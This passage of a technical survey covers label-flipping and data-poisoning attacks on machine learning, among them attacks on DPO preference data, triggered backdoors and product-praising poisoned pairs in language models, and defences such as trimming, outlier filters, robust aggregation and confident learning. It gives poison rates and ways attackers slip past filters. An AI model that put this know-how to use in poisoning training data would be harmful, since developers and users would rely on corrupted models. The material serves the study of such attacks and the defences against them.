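The printed rule ranks pairs by the absolute value of the alignment, so it can pick a vector that points the wrong way and makes r longer. This cannot happen under the conditions of the paper's recovery guarantee, which require dissimilar vectors, but it can happen on real data.

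The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A) lets each vector appear any whole number of times. It uses standard methods for lattices (regular grids of points) to find a combination close to −g†. A penalty discourages using a vector more than once and keeps the number of flips low. If the penalty is too large, the algorithm picks too few flips, and no single setting works for every problem. BAL-A is also much slower, so it suits only small sets of pairs.

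Yang and colleagues tested the algorithms on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of Reddit replies with preferences inferred from votes. They drew some pairs at random, added up their vectors, and used the total as the target, so a solution always existed. With seven flips among 50 pairs, both algorithms found all seven, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in 0.00014 seconds. With ten flips among 401 pairs, BMP-A did better on a subset chosen to have dissimilar vectors than on a random one. The models trained on the recovered flips came close to the target policy, but this is weak evidence of success, because they came about as close when the algorithms had picked many of the wrong pairs.

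*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), a paper on defences by the same researchers, tests BMP-A on a harder task. The experiment used 160,000 SHP pairs, and the target model was as far from the reference as the clean model, but in the opposite direction. Flipping every label would reach this target exactly. BMP-A flipped 30% of the labels and cancelled all but 9% of g†. It changed the model about seven times as much as the same number of random flips.

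Flipping fewer labels fell well short of this extreme target. In tests on three datasets, flipping 5% of the labels left 67% to 70% of g† uncancelled, and flipping 10% left about half.

### Dropping the pairs that could matter most

The constant shift also helps the defender, because its length, s = β‖v‖, is the same whichever response is labelled the winner. The defender can therefore calculate s from data that may already contain flips. Trim-K, the defence in the second paper, removes the K pairs with the largest s and trains on the rest. K should be at least the number of flips. Trim-K removes the pairs whose flips could do the most harm, whether or not they have been flipped, whereas trimmed regression is meant to remove those with false labels.

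Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives the pair ranked r a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), where a larger τ makes the trimming gentler. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top-ranked pair has a weight of 0.09 and the 48,000th has a weight of almost 1. All other pairs have a weight of 1.

Yang and colleagues split the resulting error in the gradient into two parts. One is the harm done by the defence itself, since removing pairs changes the gradient even if every label is true. The other is the effect of the flips that survive. With N pairs in total, let S be the sum of the K removed scores and δ the largest score that remains. However the attacker chooses up to K flips, the average gradient differs from that of DPO on clean data by at most

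(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term covers the harm done by the defence, and the second covers whatever part of the attack survives it. With 1,000 pairs, K = 100, δ = 1 and removed scores averaging 1.5, the bound is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36.

With no defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N, which is 0.15 here. The bound for Trim-K contains S/N plus other positive terms, so it is never a better guarantee than the one for plain DPO. Trimming helps in the worst case only if the harm it does is far below the 0.25 allowed for it. In this example the harm would have to be below about 0.04, which is possible if the model would learn much the same from the removed pairs as from the rest.

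Yang and colleagues bound the change in the trained parameters by dividing the gradient bound by the minimum curvature of the loss, which can be very small. They therefore also test versions with a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which increases the curvature but pulls the model towards the reference.

The next table gives results, as KL divergences, for the 160,000 SHP pairs with 30% of labels flipped. The divergences measure how much the model's probabilities over 100 candidate responses differ from those of a model trained by plain DPO on clean data. The highest-impact attack flips the pairs with the largest s, and the targeted attack is BMP-A, described above. Robust DPO and WDPO are earlier methods.

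| Method | No attack | Random | Highest-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
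| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best against the highest-impact attack, which flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, so most of them stayed in the training data, and it also removed many correctly labelled pairs. The penalty lowered the divergence under this attack from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming lowered it only a little further.

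WDPO, designed for changes in the user population, did best against the targeted attack. But its divergence was about 0.1 in every column, even with no attack. This is probably because it also penalises distance from the reference and so learns less from any labels, true or false.

The zeros for Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K in the no-attack column are for a defender who knows there was no attack and sets K to 0. When the defender wrongly expected 30% flips, the divergence on clean data was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

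Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of the SHP, Anthropic HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback-Binarized datasets. The divergences from these tests cover only two candidate responses per prompt, so they are not comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
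| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, plain DPO matched or beat every method in the table. With 30% flipped, the penalty helped a lot and trimming added at most 0.004. A developer who expects few flips would lose more from these defences than from the attack, at least by this measure.

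### Why corrections for random noise fail

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published in 2024, corrects for labellers who make random mistakes. If ℓ(z) is the DPO loss and e the assumed share of wrong labels, it replaces ℓ(z) with

[(1 − e) ℓ(z) − e ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e).

With e = 0.3, the loss for each recorded label is multiplied by 1.75 and the loss for the opposite label by −0.75. If every label independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the errors cancel on average, so the expected loss equals the loss on correct labels. In Yang and colleagues' test with random flips, robust DPO's divergence was about a quarter of plain DPO's.

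An attacker can break the cancellation by concentrating the flips in one group of similar pairs. If a share q of the group's labels is false, plain DPO adds an average of qz to the clean loss, and this added term pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Robust DPO with e = 0.3 adds (2.5q − 0.75)z, which is zero when q is 0.3, as intended. But if the attacker has flipped 80% of the group's labels, robust DPO adds 1.25z, while plain DPO adds 0.8z. The correction makes the attack stronger in any group where more than half of the labels are false. In a group with no false labels, it pushes the model too far towards the true answers.

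This fits the results in the table. Robust DPO had about twice plain DPO's divergence under the highest-impact attack and nearly four times under the targeted one, even though it used the exact flip rate. DR-DPO, which gives less weight to pairs the model fits badly, had a similar divergence of 1.066 under the targeted attack. Once a model has begun to learn the false labels, it fits the true labels that contradict them badly, so DR-DPO gives those true labels less weight.

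### How far the log-linear theory reaches

A flip adds z to the DPO loss for any model, including a full language model, but z is linear in the parameters only in the log-linear case. In a neural network, the flip shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the gradients of log π(a|x) and log π(b|x), which changes with the parameters. An attacker can still compute these shifts at the target parameters and choose flips that make the total gradient zero there, but training may end somewhere else. Computing the shifts also takes a separate pass through the network for every pair.

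The result also holds exactly for a reward model that is linear in fixed features. But what the language model learns from that reward model also depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K on a neural network with 272 parameters on top of frozen features. With 30% targeted flips, the divergence was 0.213 for plain DPO, 0.297 for plain Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recalculating the scores every 500 training steps improved the last figure to 0.106. The pattern matches the log-linear results, but the network is far smaller than a language model, and none of these experiments had a model generate text.

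### Attacks on full language models

Experiments on language models show that flips alone are much weaker than attacks that also change the text. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) with DPO on 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. To make the models give harmful responses, the attacker trained a model on clean data and flipped the pairs with the largest margins z under that model. In a log-linear model, z measures how far a flip's shift vector points in the direction that clean training moved the parameters, so these flips oppose that training most directly.

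When the attack on Mistral used only label flips, the attacker had to flip about 25% of the labels, or some 10,600, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues call this impractical. The percentage is similar to that in the log-linear tests, where BMP-A had to flip 20% to 30% of the labels to come near its target.

Their better-known figure of 0.5% is for a backdoor attack. The attacker adds a trigger to the end of each chosen prompt as well as swapping the responses, so this is not strictly label flipping. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's responses to prompts with the trigger on a five-point scale. Poisoning about 212 chosen pairs raised the rating to 3.42, compared with 2.26 for the same number of random pairs. With 4% of pairs poisoned, the ratings were 4.24 for chosen pairs and 3.43 for random ones. The best pairs to poison also depend on the model.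 Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either, so an attacker who can only study a substitute model may choose badly.

Attackers who can inject whole preference pairs need far fewer of them. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer. They had another language model rewrite good responses to mention the subject in the desired tone, then added pairs in which these responses were labelled as preferred. They injected 3,500 pairs into SHP (1% of the dataset) and 2,000 into part of HH-RLHF (4.6% of that part).

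The 3-billion-parameter reward model learned to prefer the planted responses even to the good ones they were based on. It preferred them 88% of the time on HH-RLHF, up from 22% without the attack, and 90% on SHP, up from 65%. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the attack.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model in three rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to every prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward. They counted the attack as successful if the share of prompts for which the model mentioned the subject in the desired tone rose over the rounds and reached at least 10%. The attack succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, subject and tone. For 10 of the 12 combinations with a positive tone, the final model praised the subject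 in response to at least 95% of test prompts.

An attacker could not make a model praise Coca Cola by flipping labels unless the dataset already contained responses praising it. Flipping is better suited to exaggerating a quality that existing responses have to varying degrees. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind, which flipped the labels on selected pairs so that the reward model favoured long responses. The language model's replies became longer as a result.

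Training the reward model on separate data from the language model may help. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's responses, and it rarely chose one with a planted mention until most of the responses contained one. They did not retrain the language model on these choices, so it is unknown how well the defence works over a full training run.

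Pathmanathan and colleagues tested whether filters developed for image classifiers could find the poisoned pairs in their backdoor experiments. Filters that looked for unusual internal representations or clusters of unusual gradients did not separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss also missed most of the poisoned pairs. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs chosen by margin, probably because the model had learned the backdoor and fitted their false labels very well. This filter did not work on poisoned pairs chosen at random, so an attacker who expected it could avoid it by choosing pairs that way, although this would weaken the attack somewhat.

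## Removing outliers from data and from updates

Outlier removal, also called data sanitisation, is the oldest general defence against poisoning. The developer deletes the training examples that look unlike the rest, then trains as usual. One version, trimmed regression, removes the examples that a model fits worst. Most other versions measure distances between inputs, either directly or in a feature space, where a model represents each input as a list of numbers.

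Some detectors score each example using only its input. One finds the few directions in which the data vary most and deletes inputs with a large component outside them. Another deletes inputs that lie far from their nearest neighbours. Neither can detect a label flip, because changing labels does not change these scores.

### Distance to the class average

A detector can notice a flip only if its rule uses the label. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed two such rules for problems with two classes. For an input x, let a be the average input of the class on its label and b the average of the other class. The rules keep the example if it meets these conditions:

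- Sphere rule: ‖x − a‖ ≤ r, so x is close enough to its class average.
- Slab rule: |(x − a)·(a − b)| ≤ s, so x is close enough to its class average when measured only along the line between the two averages.

The defender sets r and s for each class so that the rules delete a chosen share of the data, such as 5%.

After an example's label is flipped, both rules compare its input with the wrong class's average. Suppose the two classes' averages are a distance D apart, and the mean squared distance of each class's examples from their own average is R². The mean squared distance of flipped examples from the wrong average is then R² + D². The sphere rule therefore works only if D is large compared with R.

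Suppose the inputs have 100 features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical example is about 10 from its class average. If the two class averages are 1 apart, flipping an example's label raises its typical distance from the average of its labelled class only to about 10.05. A sphere rule that deletes 5% of clean examples deletes about 6% of randomly flipped ones. The slab rule leaves out the 99 features that do not separate the classes, but deletes only 17% of the flipped examples. If the averages are 5 apart, the sphere rule deletes about half of the flipped examples and the slab rule nearly all of them. An attacker who knows the rules can do better than random flipping by choosing only examples that will pass after they are flipped.

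### Rejection on negative impact

A defender can also measure the harm an example does. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed a method called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) to protect the email filter SpamBayes. For each new message:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
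3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with five random draws, and reject the new message if the average harm is large.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on the attack described in the first section, in which spam stuffed with ordinary words makes the filter more likely to mark legitimate mail as spam. Adding one attack message to the training set caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for an ordinary spam message. With a threshold between these values, RONI caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

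RONI failed against a more focused attack, which aimed to block one particular future email. The attack messages did little harm to accuracy on the validation messages, so they looked normal. A variant called targeted RONI measures the effect on the attacked prediction alone, but the defender has to know which prediction that is. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes this variant and points out that examples that are harmful only in combination may evade both versions.

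Flips can easily have this property. In the class-average classifier from the first section, ten negatives lie at 0, ten positives lie at 10, and the boundary is at 5. Suppose the validation set also contains a positive at 6. Adding one example at 10 with a false negative label moves the boundary to 5.45, which causes no errors, so RONI accepts it. RONI would accept a second and a third for the same reason if it tested each one separately against the clean data. Together, the three move the boundary to 6.15, and the classifier misclassifies the positive at 6.

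### Outliers inside a trained network

Images of the same class can differ greatly in their pixels, so distances between raw images are little help in finding outliers. Three defences against backdoors instead train a network on the suspect data and look for outliers in its feature space, one class at a time. They rely on the poisoned examples in a class sharing something that the clean ones lack.

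Spectral signatures, which Tran and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for a direction in which the class is unusually stretched:

1. Run the trained network on every example with a given label and record the features from one of its later layers.
2. Subtract the class average, then find the direction in which the features vary most.
3. Score each example by the square of its component in that direction.
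4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the defender expects to be poisoned, and retrain.

If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the features of the poisoned examples are shifted by a distance Δ, the variance in the direction of the shift grows by ε(1 − ε)Δ². With 5% poison and a shift of 10, this adds 4.75. If the clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction, the variance in the direction of the shift rises to 5.75, which clearly stands out.

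But clean features also vary more in some directions than in others. If they have a variance of 9 in another direction, such as the one that separates close-up photographs from distant ones, spectral signatures picks that direction and deletes harmless examples. To correct for this, SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, estimates the average and covariance of the clean features with methods that tolerate some poison, then rescales the features so that the clean ones have a variance of about 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance of 9 falls to 1, while the variance in the poisoned direction stays at 5.75. SPECTRE also scores examples on several high-variance directions at once, which helps when the poison does not all lie in one direction.

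Activation clustering, also from 2018, reduces the features of each class to a few dimensions and divides the examples into two clusters. If one cluster is unusually small, or the two are unusually far apart, the defender treats the suspect cluster as poisoned. The method can fail when a class has two natural kinds, such as sevens written with and without a crossbar, or when the poisoned examples are too scattered to form a cluster.

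All three methods look for unusual examples without checking whether those examples cause the behaviour that worries the defender. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) makes this objection to outlier detection in general, noting that it can select benign outliers.

Flipped labels can also be hard to detect as outliers. If an attacker relabels trucks as deer, a network that still represents them as trucks will put them in a separate cluster within the deer class. But a network that has memorised the false labels may represent them much like real deer, which hides them. In a label-only backdoor such as FLIP, no training image contains the trigger, so there may be no group of images that strongly activates the backdoor's features. Deletion also lowers clean accuracy, as measurements in the next section show.

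### Dragging the averages

The main objection to outlier removal is that the defender decides what counts as normal using data the attacker has already changed. Steinhardt and colleagues studied this problem by comparing two defenders that both combine the sphere and slab rules. One is an oracle that knows the true class averages, which no real defender does, and the other computes them from the poisoned data.

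The experiments tested linear SVMs on two image problems, telling handwritten ones from sevens (MNIST-1-7) and dogs from fish (Dogfish). The attacker knew the clean data and the defence, and added examples equal in number to 30% of the clean ones. The bound in the table is an approximate upper limit on the error that any such attack could cause.

| Dataset | Error without attack | Oracle, strongest attack found | Oracle, bound | Averages from poisoned data |
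|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | at most 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | at most 4% | 10% | 22% |

The attack works mostly by rotating the slab. Suppose there are 100 negatives with an average of (0, 0) and 100 positives with an average of (10, 0). The attacker adds 50 examples labelled positive at (−5, 15). Along the original line between the averages, these examples are 15 units from the positive average and 5 units past the negative one. But adding them moves the positive average to (5, 5), which turns the line by 45 degrees. Along the new line, they are level with the positive average, so their slab distance falls from 15 to 0. Their sphere distance also falls, from 21.2 to 14.1.

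With 5% poison or less, the averages move too little for this, and Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets as resistant. IMDB film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even against the oracle. The reviews have 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant, and the class averages lie close together, so the rules exclude very little.

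### Attacks designed to pass the filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks that pass five kinds of filter: the sphere and slab rules, a filter on training loss, a nearest-neighbour filter, and one that removes inputs outside the main directions of the data. Each filter deleted 5% of every class, and the attacker added at most 3% poison.

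One of the two ideas behind these attacks is to put the poisoned examples close together. Each then has close neighbours, which helps it pass a nearest-neighbour filter. The model also tends to fit clustered examples more closely, which lowers their loss. Clustering need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class SVM or logistic regression with a fixed filter of a common kind, any result the attacker can achieve with many different examples is also achievable with copies of just two, one per class.

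The other idea is to treat the sphere and slab rules as constraints and search for the most harmful examples within them. The three attacks do this differently:

- The influence attack moves the poisoned inputs step by step in the direction that raises the test loss, and returns them to the allowed region after each step.
- The KKT attack first chooses "decoy" parameters that do badly on the test set. It then looks for allowed examples that make the training gradient zero at those parameters, much as the attack on preference data in the previous section does.
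- The min-max attack repeatedly adds the allowed example that the current model fits worst, provided the decoy parameters fit it well.

The table gives the lowest error across the filters on emails from Enron. An SVM trained on clean data had an error of 3% on these emails.

| Attack | Error with 3% poison | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
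| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

On the IMDB reviews, the min-max attack raised the error from 12% to 29%. The influence attack had little effect on MNIST-1-7, as expected from the earlier certificates. An older version of the min-max attack, without decoy parameters, reached only 10.0% error on Enron because the loss filter removed many of its poisoned examples. The loss filter also regained much of its effectiveness when the defender used a different loss function or training procedure than the attacker expected.

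### What this means for flips

All of these attacks inject examples, so the attacker chooses the inputs as well as the labels. In the rotated-slab example, the attacker needed 50 inputs at (−5, 15), where there may be no genuine data. An attacker who can only flip labels must use existing inputs. Relabelling 50 negatives at (0, 0) as positive moves the positive average from (10, 0) to about (6.7, 0). The flipped examples are then 6.7 from the positive average instead of 10, which makes them harder to detect, but the slab does not rotate.

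Direct tests suggest that flips do much less damage when the data is filtered. Koh and colleagues adapted ALFA, the SVM attack described earlier, to choose only examples that would pass the sphere rule. With 3% poison, it raised the error on Enron by about 2 percentage points, while their own attacks raised it by 15 to 20. Steinhardt and colleagues also found that examples with opposite labels made a weak attack. However, both tests added relabelled copies to the training set, and changing existing labels should do somewhat more harm.

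Some tricks for evading outlier removal still work with label flipping. An attacker can flip the labels of a group of neighbouring examples, so that each has close neighbours with the same false label. ALFA already favours flips that the retrained model fits well, which a loss filter is likely to miss.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about flips in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. They assume the defender has a trusted sample of correctly labelled examples. The filter measures how far each new example is from trusted examples of the same class, and deletes it if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of distances within the trusted sample. The attacker cannot change the trusted sample, and so cannot shift the standard used to judge new examples.

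Removing outliers worked well against injected examples. With 20% poison, the error in telling ones from sevens was 39.1% without a defence and about 7% with the best filters, compared with 3.7% on clean data. But Paudice and colleagues report that flipped labels were much harder to detect and did more harm than injected examples once the filter was in place.

The two findings are compatible. Paudice and colleagues used an injection attack that doesn't account for the filter and places its examples far from the genuine data, while Koh and colleagues designed their attacks to evade the filter. Flipped examples pass many filters even when the attacker hasn't planned for them, but an attacker who knows the filter and can place inputs freely can do more damage.

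The trusted sample in these experiments was also as large as the training set: each had 200 examples for spam and 800 for digits. A defender with that many correct labels could train on them alone.

### Outlying updates in federated learning

In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the parties, each party trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates. A dishonest party can flip its labels before training and otherwise follow the protocol. The server never sees the labels, so it can look for outliers only among the updates.

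One approach is to replace the average with a robust rule, either the median or the trimmed mean. Suppose five parties send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −5 for one parameter. The ordinary mean is −0.16, but the median is 1.0, and so is the trimmed mean when the lowest and highest values are dropped.

Flips rarely produce a value as obvious as −5. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's gradient-turning flips, for instance, got past both rules. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) note that the trimmed mean requires knowing the share of attackers. They add that the errors of both rules grow with the square root of the number of parameters, and that both discard useful information when the parties have different kinds of data. Another family of defences looks for suspiciously similar updates, on the theory that attackers with a shared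 aim will send them, but it also penalises honest parties whose data happen to be alike.

Jebreel and colleagues look only at the part of the update where flips have the clearest effect. A classifier's output layer has one neuron per class. For one training example, the gradient of the usual loss at neuron i is

pᵢ − yᵢ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 if i is the class on the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a truck a 70% probability of being a truck and 10% of being a deer. An honest party and one that relabels trucks as deer would compute these gradients:

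| Output neuron | Honest party | Dishonest party |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 |
| Deer | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 |
| Any other class | p | p |

Honest and malicious clients push the output neurons for truck and deer in opposite directions and agree on all the others. As training goes on, the gradients for the other classes shrink, but this conflict keeps the gradients for truck and deer large. A server that compares whole updates can easily miss the difference among millions of parameters.

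The defence identifies the two classes probably involved, extracts the gradients of the weights connected to their output neurons, and uses them to divide the parties into two clusters. It then drops the suspect cluster and averages the remaining updates. A later version, LFighter, treats the smaller and denser cluster as the suspect one.

Jebreel and colleagues tested the defence on three datasets with up to 50% attackers and reported lower error and a lower attack success rate than with several earlier defences. It is designed for attacks that relabel one class as another. An attacker who spreads flips over many pairs of classes would leave a weaker signal in any two neurons.

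### When the plain mean does better

Rules that drop outlying updates assume that honest parties send similar updates. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that the ordinary mean can be safer when honest parties' updates are dissimilar.

Suppose nine honest parties and one dishonest party each send a value for a parameter that helps recognise trucks. Eight of the honest parties have no truck examples and send 0. The ninth has many and sends 9, so the honest average is 1. The dishonest party has relabelled its few truck examples and sends −4. The mean of all ten values is 0.5, which differs from the honest average by 0.5. The median is 0. The trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values, is also 0 because it discards the value from the only honest party with truck examples. Both differ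 from the honest average by 1. If all nine honest parties had sent 1, the median and the trimmed mean would have matched the honest average, while the mean would still have been 0.5.

In general, let δ be the share of dishonest parties and A the greatest distance between a dishonest party's gradient and the honest average. The mean of all gradients is at most δA from the honest average, however much the honest parties differ. In the example, δ is 0.1 and A is 5, so the bound is 0.5. The error of a robust rule does depend on how much the honest parties differ, because the rule can treat unusual honest data as an attack. Peng and colleagues proved that the mean has a better error bound than robust rules when the parties' data differ enough, and that no rule can improve on the mean by more than a constant factor in that case.

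This holds only if A is limited. A party that could send any update could send −1,000 and ruin the mean, but one that only flips labels computes its gradient honestly from genuine inputs, and pᵢ − yᵢ always lies between −1 and 1. Peng and colleagues proved such a limit for softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes, and found in experiments that it also holds for neural networks.

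They also found that LFighter gets worse when the parties' data differ greatly, whereas Jebreel and colleagues describe the original defence as effective regardless of how the data are distributed. Some loss of accuracy seems likely, because honest parties whose data contain different classes can send conflicting updates for the same output neurons. Other researchers have tried keeping the robust rules but first averaging updates in small random groups, which makes the rules' inputs more alike.

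Shejwalkar and colleagues questioned in 2022 whether poisoning is a realistic threat to federated learning in commercial use. They found that the plain mean was robust when fewer than 0.1% of the parties were dishonest. Peng and colleagues consider that limit restrictive and report that the mean was also robust in their experiments with 10%. The realistic share of dishonest parties depends on the system. An attacker would need to control 1,000 phones to reach 0.1% of a million, but a single dishonest hospital is 10% of a group of ten.

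A small share of the parties can hold much of the data on a rare class. Dahme's attack relabelled about a quarter of the trucks. If a few parties together held that many, they could probably do similar damage under the plain mean.

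## Checking each label against other evidence

A filter can check whether each label fits its example, instead of looking for unusual examples. It compares the label with the labels of similar examples or with a model's prediction.

### Four tests of a label

Each test gives an example a high score when its label looks wrong. An example x has a label y and a feature vector f, scaled to length 1.

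The nearest-neighbour test finds the k examples with the most similar features and calculates

score = (number of neighbours with a label other than y) / k.

If 17 of the 20 nearest neighbours of an image labelled "deer" have other labels, its score is 0.85.

The class-average test compares the example with the average features μ_c of the examples labelled c, also scaled to length 1:

score = (largest value of f·μ_c over all classes c) − f·μ_y.

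An example scores zero if it is closest to the average of its labelled class. A truck labelled "deer" that has a similarity of 0.7 to the truck average and 0.4 to the deer average scores 0.3, the difference between the two. Flipped labels also distort these averages, so a trimmed version drops the 20% of examples in each class that are furthest from its average, then recalculates the average once.

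The loss test uses a trained model's predicted probability for the label:

score = −log p(y | x).

If the model gives a label a probability of 90%, the label's loss is 0.11; at 5%, the loss is 3.0. The test takes little extra computation for a developer who has already trained a model, but that model has learned from the same labels being tested.

Confident learning avoids part of this problem. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, split the data into four parts and have a model trained on three of them predict the fourth, so no model judges a label it has trained on. The method then sets a threshold for each class c:

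t_c = average of p(c | x) over the examples labelled c.

An example counts as a likely member of class c if p(c | x) is at least the threshold t_c. If it meets the thresholds for several classes, the method picks the most probable of those classes. If it meets none, the method leaves it out of the count. The method flags an example whose likely class differs from its label.

The thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose they are 90% for cats and 60% for dogs. The method flags an image labelled "cat" as a likely dog if the model gives it a 65% probability of being a dog, but it doesn't flag an image labelled "dog" with a 65% probability of being a cat, because the model is usually much surer about cats.

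Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 after changing 20% of the labels at random, with some kinds of error more common than others. It found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. At the lower end of both ranges, it would remove about 4,200 correctly labelled images along with 8,600 mislabelled ones. A model trained on the remaining images still reached 91% accuracy, compared with 78% for ordinary training on the full set.

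Deleting correctly labelled examples can improve accuracy. From a million Amazon reviews, the method removed about 246,000. Northcutt and colleagues cite an estimate that under 4% of the dataset's labels are wrong, so most of the deleted reviews must have been correctly labelled but hard to classify. A simple classifier's accuracy still rose from 86.3% to 89.8%.

The theory behind confident learning assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on an example's true class. An attacker can break this assumption by choosing which examples to relabel. Cross-validation stops a label from influencing its own score, but flipped labels on similar examples can still influence it. If an attacker relabels most dark cats as dogs, a model trained on three quarters of the data will learn to classify dark cats as dogs, and its predictions will match the false labels in the last quarter.

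### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Filters based on neighbours' labels date back to at least 1972. Paudice and colleagues adapted the idea to label-flipping attacks, and correct suspicious labels instead of deleting the examples:

1. Choose a number of neighbours, k, and a threshold, η, between 0.5 and 1.
2. For each training example, find the k nearest other examples by ordinary distance between inputs.
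3. Find the most common label among those neighbours and the share of them that have it.
4. If that share is at least η, give the example that label. Otherwise, leave its label alone.
5. Optionally, repeat until no label changes.

Paudice and colleagues expect their greedy attack to flip the labels of examples far from the decision boundary. The defence suits these flips because nearly all of such an example's neighbours have its true label. Near the boundary, the defence will also change some correct labels, but the researchers expect these mistakes to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm.

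Flipping 20% of the labels more than doubled the undefended classifier's error on every dataset. With the defence, the error was about the same as on clean data for the breast cancer and spam datasets, and very slightly higher for the handwritten digits. When there was no attack, the defence made the classifier slightly worse.

These experiments set η to 0.5. With two classes, at least half of the neighbours always share the most common label, so every example passes the threshold and is given its neighbours' majority label, whatever its original label was. A higher threshold changes fewer correct labels but was less effective against the attack. Larger values of k worked better when there were many flips, and smaller values worked slightly better when there were few.

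Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 trusted examples, as many as they had for training. A defender without a trusted sample would have to guess k. The attacker in their tests also did not know about the defence. An attacker who flipped most of a group of neighbouring examples could cause the defence to relabel the remaining true examples to match the false majority. Paudice and colleagues leave coordinated flips and attacks that avoid detection to future work.

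### The same test in different feature spaces

For photographs, a defender also has to choose the feature space in which to run such a test. Dey and Islam measured how much that choice matters. They attacked CIFAR-10 with FLIP, the backdoor attack that chooses 1,500 flips by imitating a model with an ordinary backdoor. They then ran the same tests on the same labels in four feature spaces:

- the last hidden layer of a ResNet-32 trained on the flipped labels
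- the same layer of a ResNet-32 trained on the clean labels
- a small and a large version of DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels, with its parameters frozen.

In the dog→cat attack, the attacker wants dogs with the trigger to be classified as cats. The nearest-neighbour test, with k = 20, had an AUROC of 0.546 when it used features from the model trained on the flipped labels, which is hardly better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.967 with features from the small DINOv2 and 0.995 with features from the model trained on clean labels.

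The next table gives AUPRC, which would be about 0.03 for random guessing.

| Feature space | Neighbours, truck→deer | Neighbours, dog→cat | Trimmed averages, truck→deer | Trimmed averages, dog→cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on flipped labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
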